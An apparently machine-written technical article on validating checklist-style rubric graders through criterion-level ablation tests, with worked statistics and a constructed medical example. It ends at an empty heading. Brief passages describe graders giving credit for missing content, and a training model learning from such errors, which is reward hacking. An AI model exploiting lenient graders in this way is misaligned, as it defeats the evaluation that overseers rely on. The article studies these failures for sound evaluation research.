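# Criterion-level ablation tests for checklist-style rubric graders

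## Rubric graders and why agreement with experts is not enough

A rubric grader is a language model that reads an answer and marks each item of a checklist as met or unmet. Developers use these graders for answers that no program can check, such as medical advice, legal analysis or long research reports. The marks add up to a score, which is used to rank systems on a benchmark or as the reward in training a new model. A criterion-level ablation test checks whether each mark depends on the words it should depend on. A tester takes an answer that meets an item, deletes or corrupts only the words that satisfy it, and runs the grader again. The mark for that item should change to unmet, and the other marks should stay the same.

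Developers usually check a grader by comparing its marks with those of human experts. This comparison is useful, but a grader can match experts on most marks even if its marks do not depend on the individual rubric items at all.

The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives each dimension of quality its own score, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the answer. Ablation tests suit atomic rubrics best, because a true-or-false criterion has a clear correct verdict before and after the edit. (Many papers call the grader a judge or a verifier.)

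### From checklist to score

Here is a constructed example. A patient who has had a stent fitted, a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open, asks a chatbot how often to have check-ups. The rubric has four criteria:

- The answer asks where the patient lives.
- The answer gives a check-up interval.
- The answer names warning symptoms.
- The answer says to keep taking prescribed medication.

The grader receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and returns a verdict of met or unmet on each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the verdicts into a score with a weighted sum:

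score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the verdict is "met" and 0 if it is "unmet". Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between tasks whose rubrics differ in length. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion by importance and assign a weight of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, and 0.3 to optional ones.

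Suppose the check-up interval and the medication advice are essential, the warning symptoms important and the question about location optional, for a total weight of 3.0. An answer that leaves out only the interval deserves 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. If the grader credits the interval anyway, the answer gets 1.00, a third of it for missing content. Gunjal and colleagues used scores of this kind as the reward for training a small model, so the model would have learned from errors like this one.

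Rubrics often include faults that an answer should avoid, and the formula can count these in two ways. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them positively ("The response avoids misinformation") with a weight of 0.9, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the fault. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, allows negative weights instead. A verdict of "met" then means that the fault is present, and the negative weight lowers the sum. The denominator includes only the positive weights, and the framework clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. If a rubric has only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the penalties incurred.

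The two conventions give different scores. Suppose the stent rubric had a fifth criterion, with a weight of 0.9, about telling the patient to stop a medicine without asking a doctor. An empty answer doesn't give that advice, so it scores 0.9 out of 3.9, or 0.23, under the positive phrasing and 0 under the negative weight. A grader that marks criteria as met too readily inflates the score under the positive phrasing and deflates it under the negative weight.

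Some systems don't give a separate verdict on each criterion. In a second method from Gunjal and colleagues, the grader reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. That method did best overall in their experiments, but it produces no individual verdicts that a criterion-level test could examine.

### Isolated and joint grading

In isolated grading, each call to the model contains the question, the full answer and a single criterion, so the stent rubric takes four calls. In joint grading, one call contains all four criteria and returns four verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a condition that an ideal grader would satisfy:

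M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r] for all rubrics R and R′ that contain r

M is the grader, c is the conversation, and r is one criterion. The grader's verdict on a criterion should not depend on which other criteria accompany it. Real graders violate this condition, some of them often.

Both modes are common. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch) makes one call per criterion, partly to limit the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a work shifts the scores on separate criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, puts the entire rubric for a report, often around a hundred items, into one prompt because this is much more efficient.

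Isolated grading removes the other criteria from the prompt but leaves in the rest of the answer. A grader judging only the check-up interval still receives the warning symptoms, the tidy layout and the confident tone. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, condensed from a real one, from a benchmark that presents one criterion at a time. The criterion required a coding assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to paste a secret key, but it cited the hidden rule while refusing. The grader marked the criterion as met on the ground that the assistant had revealed no secrets, although the criterion was about the hidden instructions.

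### How developers validate graders

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows the standard procedure. The team sampled 159 items, three for each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three reviewers judged every criterion without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's, and their majority vote became the reference. The main measure was macro F1. For each class of verdict, F1 is

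F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the verdicts of that class that the grader gave correctly, FP those it gave wrongly and FN those it missed. Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 for met and the F1 for unmet, so a grader cannot score well by always giving the commoner verdict. The team would accept the grader if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the reviewers' own values, or if its 95% confidence interval included the reviewers' mean.

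Good graders now come close to people on measures like this. Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 human-labeled pairs, each made up of an output and a criterion. They scored graders by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. On research reports, the best grader scored 94.7, compared with a human reference of 94.49. On the records of coding agents, the best grader scored 89.4, compared with 90.50. Luan and colleagues compared three models with three financial analysts on 4,052 verdicts. Models agreed with analysts 84.8% of the time on average, and analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time.

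Medical conversations seem harder to grade. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a panel of five graders on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The panel's majority verdict reached a macro F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority, but only 0.619 with the benchmark's official grading prompt. Physicians also often disagree with one another on this benchmark, which limits how high any grader can score.

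### A grader that agrees 85% of the time and checks nothing

High agreement with experts still does not show what a grader's verdicts are based on. In another constructed case, experts find that half the answers in a validation set are strong and meet 90% of their criteria, while the other half are weak and meet 20%. The grader forms one impression of each answer, then passes every criterion for a strong answer and none for a weak one. For 200 verdicts, split evenly between strong and weak answers, the counts are:

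| Verdicts | Experts: met | Experts: unmet | Grader | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on strong answers | 90 | 10 | met on all 100 | 90 |
| 100 on weak answers | 20 | 80 | unmet on all 100 | 80 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 170 verdicts out of 200, or 85%. A correction for chance does not expose it. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

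The experts mark "met" 55% of the time and the grader 50%, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Macro F1 is 0.85.

Luan and colleagues found almost exactly these averages for real graders, 84.8% and a kappa of 0.694. The averages alone cannot rule out that their graders work by overall impression, but another of their results makes that unlikely. When all three analysts agreed with one another and all three models did too, the two panels gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time.

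If a tester takes a strong reply to the stent patient that meets all four criteria and deletes the check-up interval, an expert would change the verdict on that criterion to unmet. The constructed grader still passes all four criteria because the reply is still strong as a whole. The same thing happens if the tester removes the warning symptoms or the medication advice instead.

A second constructed grader does look for the content of each criterion but gets 15% of its verdicts wrong at random. Like the first, it agrees with the experts 85% of the time and has a kappa of 0.70. If its errors are independent from one run to the next, deleting the interval changes a met verdict to unmet about 85% of the time, compared with 0% for the first grader.

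A real dataset resembles the constructed one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) included a set of long answers to Reddit questions, with human ratings of each answer on several criteria. A baseline that predicted the ratings only from whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched them 68.1% of the time. The graders that read the answers scored between 65.0% and 71.7%, and none differed significantly from the baseline. The ratings used ordered levels, so the parallel with met and unmet verdicts is loose. Still, the graders' accuracy on this set is no evidence that they judged the answers by the criteria, though it doesn't show that they relied on authorship either.

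Other common checks do not close the gap:

- **Preferences between answers.** Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, test whether a grader prefers the same one of two answers as people do. An overall impression is often enough for that, although they made it harder by selecting pairs in which, for instance, the worse answer is longer or better formatted.
- **Repeatability.** *Rubricon* (2026) found that the verdicts of GPT-5 mini agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. The impression grader would repeat itself every time.
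- **Consensus among graders.** Han and Kim had a model rewrite the clauses on which their five graders disagreed most. On news summaries the graders then agreed with one another more (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters, rose by 0.069), with no detectable change in their agreement with experts.

Reading the grader's written explanation is not a reliable check either, because the explanation can contradict the verdict. Han and Kim tested graders on a criterion that a reply meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions, using a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, correctly explained that the reply failed, then marked the criterion as met.

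Better statistics catch the crudest cases. Much of the trouble comes from pooling groups of verdicts in which "met" is common with groups in which it is rare. *DistressBench* (2026), which evaluates replies to people in crisis, reports a kappa of 0.732 for its panel of graders when it pools all verdicts and 0.563 when it averages over separate dimensions of quality. It attributes most of the drop to the skewed rates rather than to real confusion among raters. The impression grader gives the same verdict on every criterion for an answer, so measuring agreement within each answer exposes it. *DRBench Pro* (2026) does this with 3,695 verdicts on 12 research reports, computing macro F1 for each report and then averaging. Its three graders scored between 0.840 and 0.893. The constructed impression grader would get about 0.46, so the three graders do distinguish, by whatever means, between the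 criteria for a single report.

Even this check would miss a finer shortcut. A grader might credit the check-up interval whenever the reply contains a paragraph about follow-up appointments. Nearly every such paragraph includes an interval, so the grader would match the experts within each reply as well as across replies. To detect the shortcut, a tester needs a reply that has the paragraph but lacks the interval. Such replies rarely occur naturally, so the tester will usually have to make one.

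## What the test does and what it measures

A criterion-level ablation test starts from an answer for which the tester already knows the correct verdict on each criterion. In the simplest design, the answer meets every criterion in the rubric. The tester grades the intact answer, ablates the required content of one criterion (the words that satisfy it), and grades the edited answer with the same model, prompt and settings. The verdict on the ablated criterion, called the target, should flip, while the verdicts on the other, off-target criteria should stay the same. The tester repeats this for each criterion, starting from the intact answer each time, and does the same with many other answers.

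Suppose the stent patient receives this constructed reply: "Which country do you live in? Schedules differ between regions, but most patients have a check-up every six months in the first year. Go to hospital at once if you get chest pain or become breathless. Keep taking the medicines your doctor prescribed." The reply meets all four criteria. To ablate the interval, the tester changes "a check-up every six months" to "regular check-ups" and leaves the rest alone. The expected verdicts are:

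| Ablated criterion | Location | Interval | Symptoms | Medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact reply) | met | met | met | met |
| Asks where the patient lives | **unmet** | met | met | met |
| Gives a check-up interval | met | **unmet** | met | met |
| Names warning symptoms | met | met | **unmet** | met |
| Says to keep taking medication | met | met | met | **unmet** |

The stent example is based on a case in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a paper on rubrics as training rewards. The rubric in that case required the model to ask for the patient's location. The reply only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met. The first ablation in the table recreates this situation by removing the question from the reply and keeping the mention of regional differences. A grader that still marks the location criterion as met is giving unsupported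 credit, which Fan and Yoon call Vacuous Credit.

The tester has to know the correct verdicts before editing a reply. If the reply never gave an interval, the criterion requiring one is unmet both before and after the edit, so the correct verdict doesn't change. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, therefore checked each reference answer against every criterion and revised it where it fell short before making any ablation edits.

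### Two claims that need separate numbers

The test checks whether a grader's verdict on the target criterion depends on the required content, and whether its verdicts on the other criteria are independent of everything the edit changed. If both are true, removing the content flips the target verdict and leaves the others unchanged.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a valid grader: its verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the quality being graded, and must change when a minimal edit alters that quality. They note that earlier research had thoroughly documented failures of the first condition, such as verdicts that change with an answer's length or format. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for stress-testing graders, makes the same distinction, and its preliminary runs with four graders on four benchmarks gave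 widely varying results. Both works use different edits for the two conditions. An ablation test uses one edit for both, because the edit alters what matters to the target criterion and preserves what matters to the others.

A single number is not enough to describe a grader's performance on this test, as two extreme cases show. A grader that never changes a verdict after an edit makes no off-target changes, but it fails every ablation because the target verdict should have flipped. Another grader might mark every criterion as unmet after any edit, however small. It flips all the target verdicts correctly but wrongly flips all the others too.

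Pooling the verdicts hides a grader's failure to detect the edits. With a five-criterion rubric, each edited answer has one verdict that should change and four that should not, so a grader that never changes a verdict is right on 80% of them. With a twenty-criterion rubric, it is right on 95%.

### The measures

Five measures cover the two claims. The first two describe the target verdicts:

target flip rate = (target verdicts that change from met to unmet) / (target verdicts that were met before the ablation)

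award retention = (target verdicts that stay met) / (target verdicts that were met before the edit)

Award retention after an ablation is one minus the target flip rate. The denominator excludes criteria that the grader wrongly failed in the intact answer, because a verdict that is already unmet cannot flip. Fan and Yoon count this way in their deletion test. A tester should also report how many criteria are excluded, since missing half the required content in intact answers is a serious fault in a grader that the flip rate doesn't measure.

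The third measure covers the other verdicts:

off-target change rate = (off-target verdicts that change) / (all off-target verdicts)

If the intact answer meets every criterion, the grader can only wrongly change a verdict from met to unmet. If some criteria start as unmet, for instance because they describe faults the answer avoids, verdicts can change in either direction, and the tester should count the two directions separately.

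The fourth measure looks at each verdict list as a whole:

exact match = (edited answers on which every verdict is correct) / (all edited answers)

Qian and colleagues use exact match, which gives a grader credit for an edited answer only if the grader names all the violated criteria and no others. This measure becomes stricter as rubrics grow. If a grader flips the target verdict 75% of the time and keeps each off-target verdict 93% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a five-criterion list fully right with probability 0.75 × 0.93⁴, or 56%. For a twenty-criterion rubric, the probability falls to 0.75 × 0.93¹⁹, or 19%, although the grader is no worse on any single criterion. Exact-match figures from rubrics of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

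Researchers who edit product reviews use a similar set of measures. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes edits that reverse the sentiment toward one aspect of a product while leaving the sentiment toward the others unchanged. It reports how often the target sentiment reverses, how often the sentiment toward all the other aspects stays the same, and how often both happen. The paper uses a sentiment classifier to compute these measures and evaluate the edits. An ablation test uses similar measures to evaluate the grader instead, which is fair only if the edits are good.

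The fifth measure compares an ablation with a control edit, which removes a similar amount of text but leaves all the required content in place:

content effect = (award retention after the control edit) − (award retention after the ablation)

Some verdicts flip after any edit, because the grader is inconsistent or because the cut made the text read less smoothly. The control edit shows how many do, so that the tester doesn't mistake those flips for a response to the missing content. Fan and Yoon paired their deletions with control edits that removed generic statements.

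The table below applies the measures to four constructed graders, each of which marks every criterion of the intact answer as met.

| Constructed grader | Target flip rate | Off-target change rate | Exact match | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Never changes a verdict | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Fails everything after any edit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
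| Fails everything once any required content is missing | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The content effect identifies the grader that reacts to any edit, even though that grader has a perfect flip rate. It misses the grader in the last row, which responds to required content but cannot match that content to its criterion. Only the off-target verdicts show this failure, so the content effect cannot replace the off-target change rate.

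### A worked data set

In an invented example, a tester has 40 answers that each meet all five criteria of their rubric, and the grader marks every criterion as met. Ablating each criterion in turn gives 200 edited answers. After the ablations, 150 of the 200 target verdicts and 56 of the 800 off-target verdicts change. When the tester regrades identical text, 3% of verdicts change.

The target flip rate is 150/200, or 75%, and award retention is 25%. In the other 50 cases, the grader still gave credit for content that had been removed.

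The off-target change rate is 56/800, or 7%. Regrading alone would change about 24 of the 800 verdicts, so about 32 changes, or 4% of the off-target verdicts, are attributable to the edits. Regrading noise affects the flip rate much less, since it would account for only about 6 of the 150 flips.

The two rates do not determine the exact-match rate, so the tester has to count exact matches directly. If all 56 off-target changes fall on answers where the target failed to flip, 150 of the 200 lists are fully correct, or 75%. If they fall on 56 different answers where the target did flip, only 94 lists are fully correct, or 47%.

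Suppose the tester also makes 200 control edits, and the target verdict stays "met" after 192 of them. Retention is 96% after the control edits and 25% after the ablations, so the content effect is 71 percentage points. Most of the flips after ablation are therefore responses to the missing content.

### How much verdicts change without any edit

The tester has to measure the 3% baseline for the grader under test, because graders differ widely in how often they change a verdict on identical text. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed between 0.13% and 0.24% of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. An off-target change rate of 7% would be strong evidence of a fault in a grader as steady as Haiku 4.5, but it might be only noise in one as unsteady as Sonnet 4.5.

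Papers measure noise in different ways, so published figures need some care. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) collected three verdicts on each criterion in a sample from medical and science datasets. Any two verdicts agreed between 94.6% and 95.2% of the time, so about 5% of verdicts changed between runs. An ablation test also compares two runs, so this rate is the right kind of baseline.

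Other papers count the criteria on which several runs were not unanimous, which gives a higher number than comparing two runs does. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) had GPT-5 grade 200 criteria for software patches five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote half of the criteria, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, wrote the other half. The five verdicts were not unanimous on 2% of the Claude criteria and 9% of the Qwen criteria. When five verdicts split four to one, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and when they split three to two, 6 pairs do. The 9% therefore corresponds to a change rate of 3.6% to 5.4% between two runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the grader was unanimous over five runs on 99.2% of 510 criterion verdicts, which by the same arithmetic gives a change rate below 0.5%.

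The baseline should also match the direction of the changes, because a grader can be more consistent when regrading met verdicts than unmet ones, or the reverse. In the worked data set, every off-target verdict starts as met, so the relevant noise is the rate at which met verdicts become unmet on regrading.

### Confidence intervals, and why edits of one answer are not independent

The 75% flip rate is an estimate from 200 ablations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a share p of n independent yes-or-no results:

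SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of the flip rate is √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 69% to 81%.

That interval is too narrow, because the 200 ablations come from only 40 answers. The five edited versions of one answer share nearly all their text, style and layout, and make a similar overall impression on the grader. If an answer's confident tone leads the grader to keep crediting a missing interval, it will probably also lead the grader to keep crediting missing symptoms. In the extreme case, all five targets flip in 30 answers and none flip in the other 10. The flip rate is still 75%, but the tester has in effect 40 independent observations rather than 200.

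Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results from the same group. For groups of equal size m, it comes to:

clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two results from the same answer. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 in the extreme case above. With m = 5, the intervals for the flip rate are:

| Correlation within an answer | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
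|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 points | 69% to 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 points | 65% to 85% |
| 1 | 6.8 points | 62% to 88% |

Corrections of this size occur in practice. When Miller applied the clustered formula to results on DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, the standard error was about three times as large as the simple one. On a multilingual test of school mathematics, it was nearly twice as large.

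Clustering matters even more for the off-target verdicts, since each original answer contributes 20 of them. Treating the 800 verdicts as independent gives an interval of 5.2% to 8.8% for the change rate, well above the 3% from regrading. A modest correlation of 0.2 within each answer widens the interval to between 3.1% and 10.9%, so the evidence that the edits disturbed the other verdicts is borderline, especially since the 3% is also an estimate.

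New answers therefore narrow the intervals more than further edits of old ones. Ablating one criterion in each of 200 different answers would bring the interval for the flip rate back to 69% to 81%. Grading each version several times and averaging the results also helps, but it reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the grader's inconsistency. Miller also recommends comparing two conditions item by item when they share items. This applies to the content effect, because each ablation and its control edit start from the same answer.

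### Damaging an answer and watching the total score

A simpler way to test a grader is to damage an answer without aiming at any one criterion, then check whether the total score falls. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026), in *RubricRobustness*, did this with two benchmarks that use rubrics, HealthBench for medical conversations and WildBench for more general requests. They took answers that the graders had already scored and damaged them in three ways:

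- **Semantic negation** reversed the meaning of statements.
- **Stochastic deletion** removed parts of the answer at random.
- **Irrelevant addition** padded the answer with off-topic text.

Sharma and colleagues say in their lay summary that a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever someone damages the answer. They increased the share of altered sentences and measured how fast the score fell. Scores responded sharply to negation, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. They responded much less to irrelevant text, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to change before the score fell by 25%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that benchmark developers should run such tests before relying on a rubric, to make sure it penalizes basic failures.

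That expectation suits an overall judgment of quality better than a checklist. Off-topic padding leaves all the required content in place, so if the rubric has no criterion about relevance or length, every verdict should stay the same. The weak response to padding may therefore come from a gap in the rubrics rather than an error by the graders. Sharma and colleagues partly treat it that way, since they present their method as a check on what rubrics cover. In an ablation test, the same padding could serve as a control edit.

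The total score also conceals which verdicts changed. With the weights from the stent example (1.0 each for the interval and the medication, 0.7 for the symptoms and 0.3 for the location), deleting the interval should lower the score from 1.00 to 0.67. Three different verdict lists produce exactly that score:

- The grader fails the interval and passes everything else, which is correct.
- It fails the medication advice, which is still there, and credits the missing interval.
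- It fails both the symptoms and the location question, and credits the missing interval.

A tester who watches only the total would accept all three.

Tests of the total score are still useful for finding gross failures, and they take little work because nobody has to locate the content each criterion requires. *RubricsTree* (2026), a framework for evaluating health assistants, used one to compare its own grading method with a simpler baseline. The total scores were enough to show that the baseline was broken. For one of three patient profiles, its scores on questions about symptoms rose when the answers got worse, under all four types of damage.

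### Where the expectation came from

The idea of editing a text to change one quality and leave the others alone predates rubric graders. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) applied it to automatic metrics, programs that give a machine-written text a single score. Researchers usually validated a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings of overall quality. Sai and colleagues showed that human ratings of separate qualities, such as fluency and coverage, often correlate only weakly with one another, so one overall score cannot represent all of them.

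They wrote 34 edit templates covering 18 criteria and six tasks, including translation, summarization and dialogue. Each template was meant to change quality "only along this specific criteria". To test factual correctness, for example, a template changes "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". Other templates served the same purpose as control edits by making harmless changes, such as replacing "We are" with "We're", that should not lower the score.

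Fifteen annotators judged how much each kind of edit changed a text, on a scale from 0 to 10. Sai and colleagues then compared the human change with the metric's change, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1:

s = (h(p̂) − h(p)) − (f(p̂) − f(p))

Here p is the original text, p̂ the edited text, h the human score and f the metric's score. If people lower their score by 0.8 and the metric lowers its score by 0.1, s is −0.7, so the metric has missed most of the damage. Among 25 metrics, several that correlated relatively well with human ratings did poorly on this test. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, all built on the language model BERT, largely missed negations and name changes in translations.

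Award retention is a special case of this formula. For a true-or-false criterion, the correct score is 1 before the ablation and 0 after it. If the grader marked the criterion as met in the intact answer, f(p) is also 1, and s reduces to −f(p̂). Then s is 0 when the verdict flips and −1 when the grader still awards the credit, so the average of s over many ablations is the negative of the award retention.

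The formula has no counterpart to the off-target change rate. The metrics returned one score for each text, so Sai and colleagues could design an edit to affect a single quality but could not check it against separate verdicts on the other qualities. In newer work on rubrics, *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) instructs the editing model to make the smallest change that causes the target criterion to fail while every other criterion stays satisfied.

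## Making edits that change one criterion and nothing else

An edit can change more than the target criterion even when the editing model is asked for the smallest possible change. *Rubrics on Trial* describes an example with a multiple-choice question whose answer is option C. The rubric's only criterion was that the answer selects option C, and a proposed second criterion required the answer to check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps. To make a good answer fail the proposed criterion, the editing model removed the whole justification. The edited answer still met the existing criterion, but it had lost much more than a second step. A model that compared the two versions preferred the original because it justified its choice, not because it used two steps. Merging the two steps into one would have made the answer fail the proposed criterion while keeping the justification.

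*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), published a year before Sai and colleagues' edit templates, recommends that dataset creators make small edits by hand to their own test items, usually reversing the correct label. For example, changing "two" to "three" in a true sentence about two dogs facing each other in a photograph makes the sentence false and leaves the other words unchanged. Any misleading cue in the original wording survives the edit, so a model that relies on the cue gives the same answer as before, which is now wrong. Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets, and model performance fell by as much as 25%. One person typically produced 1,000 edited items in about a week.

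They didn't use models to write or choose the edits, for two reasons. An automatic method that reliably reverses the correct label usually needs a model that can already do the task, and edits chosen by watching a model's answers fit that model's quirks. The first reason has weakened since 2020, and Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 write their deletions. The second still applies to anyone who revises an ablation after seeing how the grader under test responds to it.

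### The editing procedure

For each target criterion, the tester takes six steps:

1. Confirm that the original answer meets the criterion.
2. Mark every passage that satisfies it, including paraphrases and later reminders.
3. Delete or corrupt all the marked passages and leave the other words alone.
4. Repair the grammar without adding information.
5. Have a person or a model that took no part in the editing judge every criterion again.
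6. Make a control edit of the same kind and size that leaves all the required content in place.

Marking every passage that an edit must delete is difficult. For *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gathered seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support a label. They call markings sufficient if they contain enough evidence to justify the label, and comprehensive if they contain all of it. An ablation needs comprehensive markings, because a single surviving passage can keep the criterion met. Several of the original datasets had only sufficient markings, so DeYoung and colleagues collected comprehensive ones for part of the data. Annotators also disagreed about which words to mark, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.62 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 on checking factual claims. Two people should therefore mark each answer independently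 and settle their differences before anyone deletes anything.

A tester can also check for leftover content by having a small model answer multiple-choice questions using only the edited response. Fan and Yoon use this method in their training reward, and they keep only questions that the model gets wrong without the response. If the model can still work out from the edited stent reply how often check-ups take place, the editor has probably missed a passage.

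Repairing grammar can accidentally add content. The constructed stent reply contains the clause "most patients have a check-up every six months in the first year". Deleting "every six months" leaves the fluent sentence "most patients have a check-up in the first year", but a reader could take this to mean one check-up a year, which is still an interval. Deleting the whole clause avoids the problem.

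### Confirming the new verdicts

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) show in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* why someone has to check the edited answers. They sampled 500 conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench and chose one criterion for each. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. A second small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded both. Its verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs.

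Bagaria and colleagues checked the answers qualitatively, but they acknowledge that ambiguous criteria or badly constructed answers may have contributed to the result. Without a count of how many answers actually satisfied or violated their criterion, we can't tell how much of the other 62.3% came from the grader's errors and how much from the writer's. The two answers in each pair were also written separately rather than edited from one text, so they could differ in many other ways.

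Qian and colleagues used a stricter check. After each edit, they judged the answer against every criterion again and kept the edit only if the targeted verdicts had changed and all the others had not. Otherwise they revised the edit, and discarded it if revision failed. They kept 1,498 answers that violate a single criterion, from 1,500 original cases. Clean edits were somewhat harder to make when the answer had to violate criteria in several dimensions of quality at once, and they kept 1,409 answers of that kind.

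Qian and colleagues do not specify whether people or a model made the judgments in this check. The grader under test must not make them, because the tester would then discard every ablation that the grader failed to notice, and the grader would pass on all the rest. A different model is safer, but it may miss the same ablations. If a model does the checking, people should judge a random sample of the edits, including some that the model rejected.

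Even a modest number of bad edits distorts the results. In the invented data set used earlier, 150 of 200 target verdicts flipped, a rate of 75%. Suppose 20 of the ablations had left a mention of the required content in place, and the grader had correctly kept those verdicts at met. The flip rate on the 180 valid ablations is then 150/180, or 83%. Edits that remove too much distort the off-target verdicts, because a grader that correctly changes its verdict on another damaged criterion appears to be wrong.

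Checking the other criteria can also miss unintended changes. In the multiple-choice case, no existing criterion covered the lost justification, so no verdict could have revealed the loss. The person who confirms the verdicts should therefore also compare the two versions and note any other change in quality.

### Deletion, vague text and wrong values

An editor can make a criterion fail by deleting the required content, replacing it with vague text on the same topic, or replacing it with a wrong value. To compare all three on the stent reply, the tester has to tighten the criterion about the interval. As worded so far, it requires only that the answer gives an interval, and a wrong interval is still an interval. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, asks for self-contained criteria that state any values the grader needs. A self-contained version is "The answer gives a check-up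 interval of six months for the first year". The edits are then:

| Edit | The sentence after the edit | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Schedules differ between regions." | Credit although the answer does not address the point |
| Vague text | "Schedules differ between regions, but most patients have regular check-ups in the first year." | Credit for the right topic |
| Wrong value | "Schedules differ between regions, but most patients have a check-up every two months in the first year." | Credit for any value of the right kind |

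The three verdicts are more informative together than separately. If deleting the text flips the verdict but replacing it with vague text doesn't, the grader is probably matching topics. If both of those edits flip the verdict but the wrong value doesn't, the grader checks that an interval is present without comparing it with the one in the criterion. If deletion doesn't flip the verdict, the verdict must depend on something else, perhaps the rest of the reply or the grader's assumptions about what a good reply contains.

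Graders make these errors in practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts cases in which graders credited criteria that the answers had not met. In 21.1% of the cases, the grader checked only whether the answer was on topic, and in another 17.9% it inferred a claim that the answer never made. Vague text makes both errors more likely. In about 8%, the grader accepted a related but different concept, which is closer to the wrong-value edit. The proportions were similar for a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, although the weak grader produced about seven times as many cases.

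An editor can also make an answer fail a criterion by replacing the required action with a different one. For example, if the criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, the editor can replace "Which country do you live in?" with "How old are you?", which is still a sensible question to ask the patient.

Deletion is the easiest edit to verify but changes the length most. Vague text keeps the length and layout nearly constant, but the editor has to make sure the new words don't satisfy the criterion. A wrong value usually changes only a word or two, but it makes the answer false, so a criterion such as "contains no medical errors" should now fail as well. Fan and Yoon's reward similarly has separate scores for whether a response contains the required information and whether it fulfills the requirement correctly, so a response with the wrong sample size passes the first check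 and fails the second. A tester with time for only one kind of edit should probably choose vague text, because it reproduces two common errors and changes little else in the answer.

The control edit should match the ablation in kind as well as in size:

| Ablation | Matching control edit on the stent reply |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Delete a sentence that no criterion needs |
| Vague text | Reword "have a check-up every six months" as "see their doctor at six-month intervals" |
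| Wrong value | Change "most patients" to "many patients" |

The stent reply contains almost no neutral text, so the tester would first have to add a neutral sentence, such as "I hope you are recovering well from the procedure and getting plenty of rest". The intact version and all the ablated versions must include this sentence, and only the control edit removes it. Longer answers usually contain enough neutral text already.

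### Criteria that resist a clean edit

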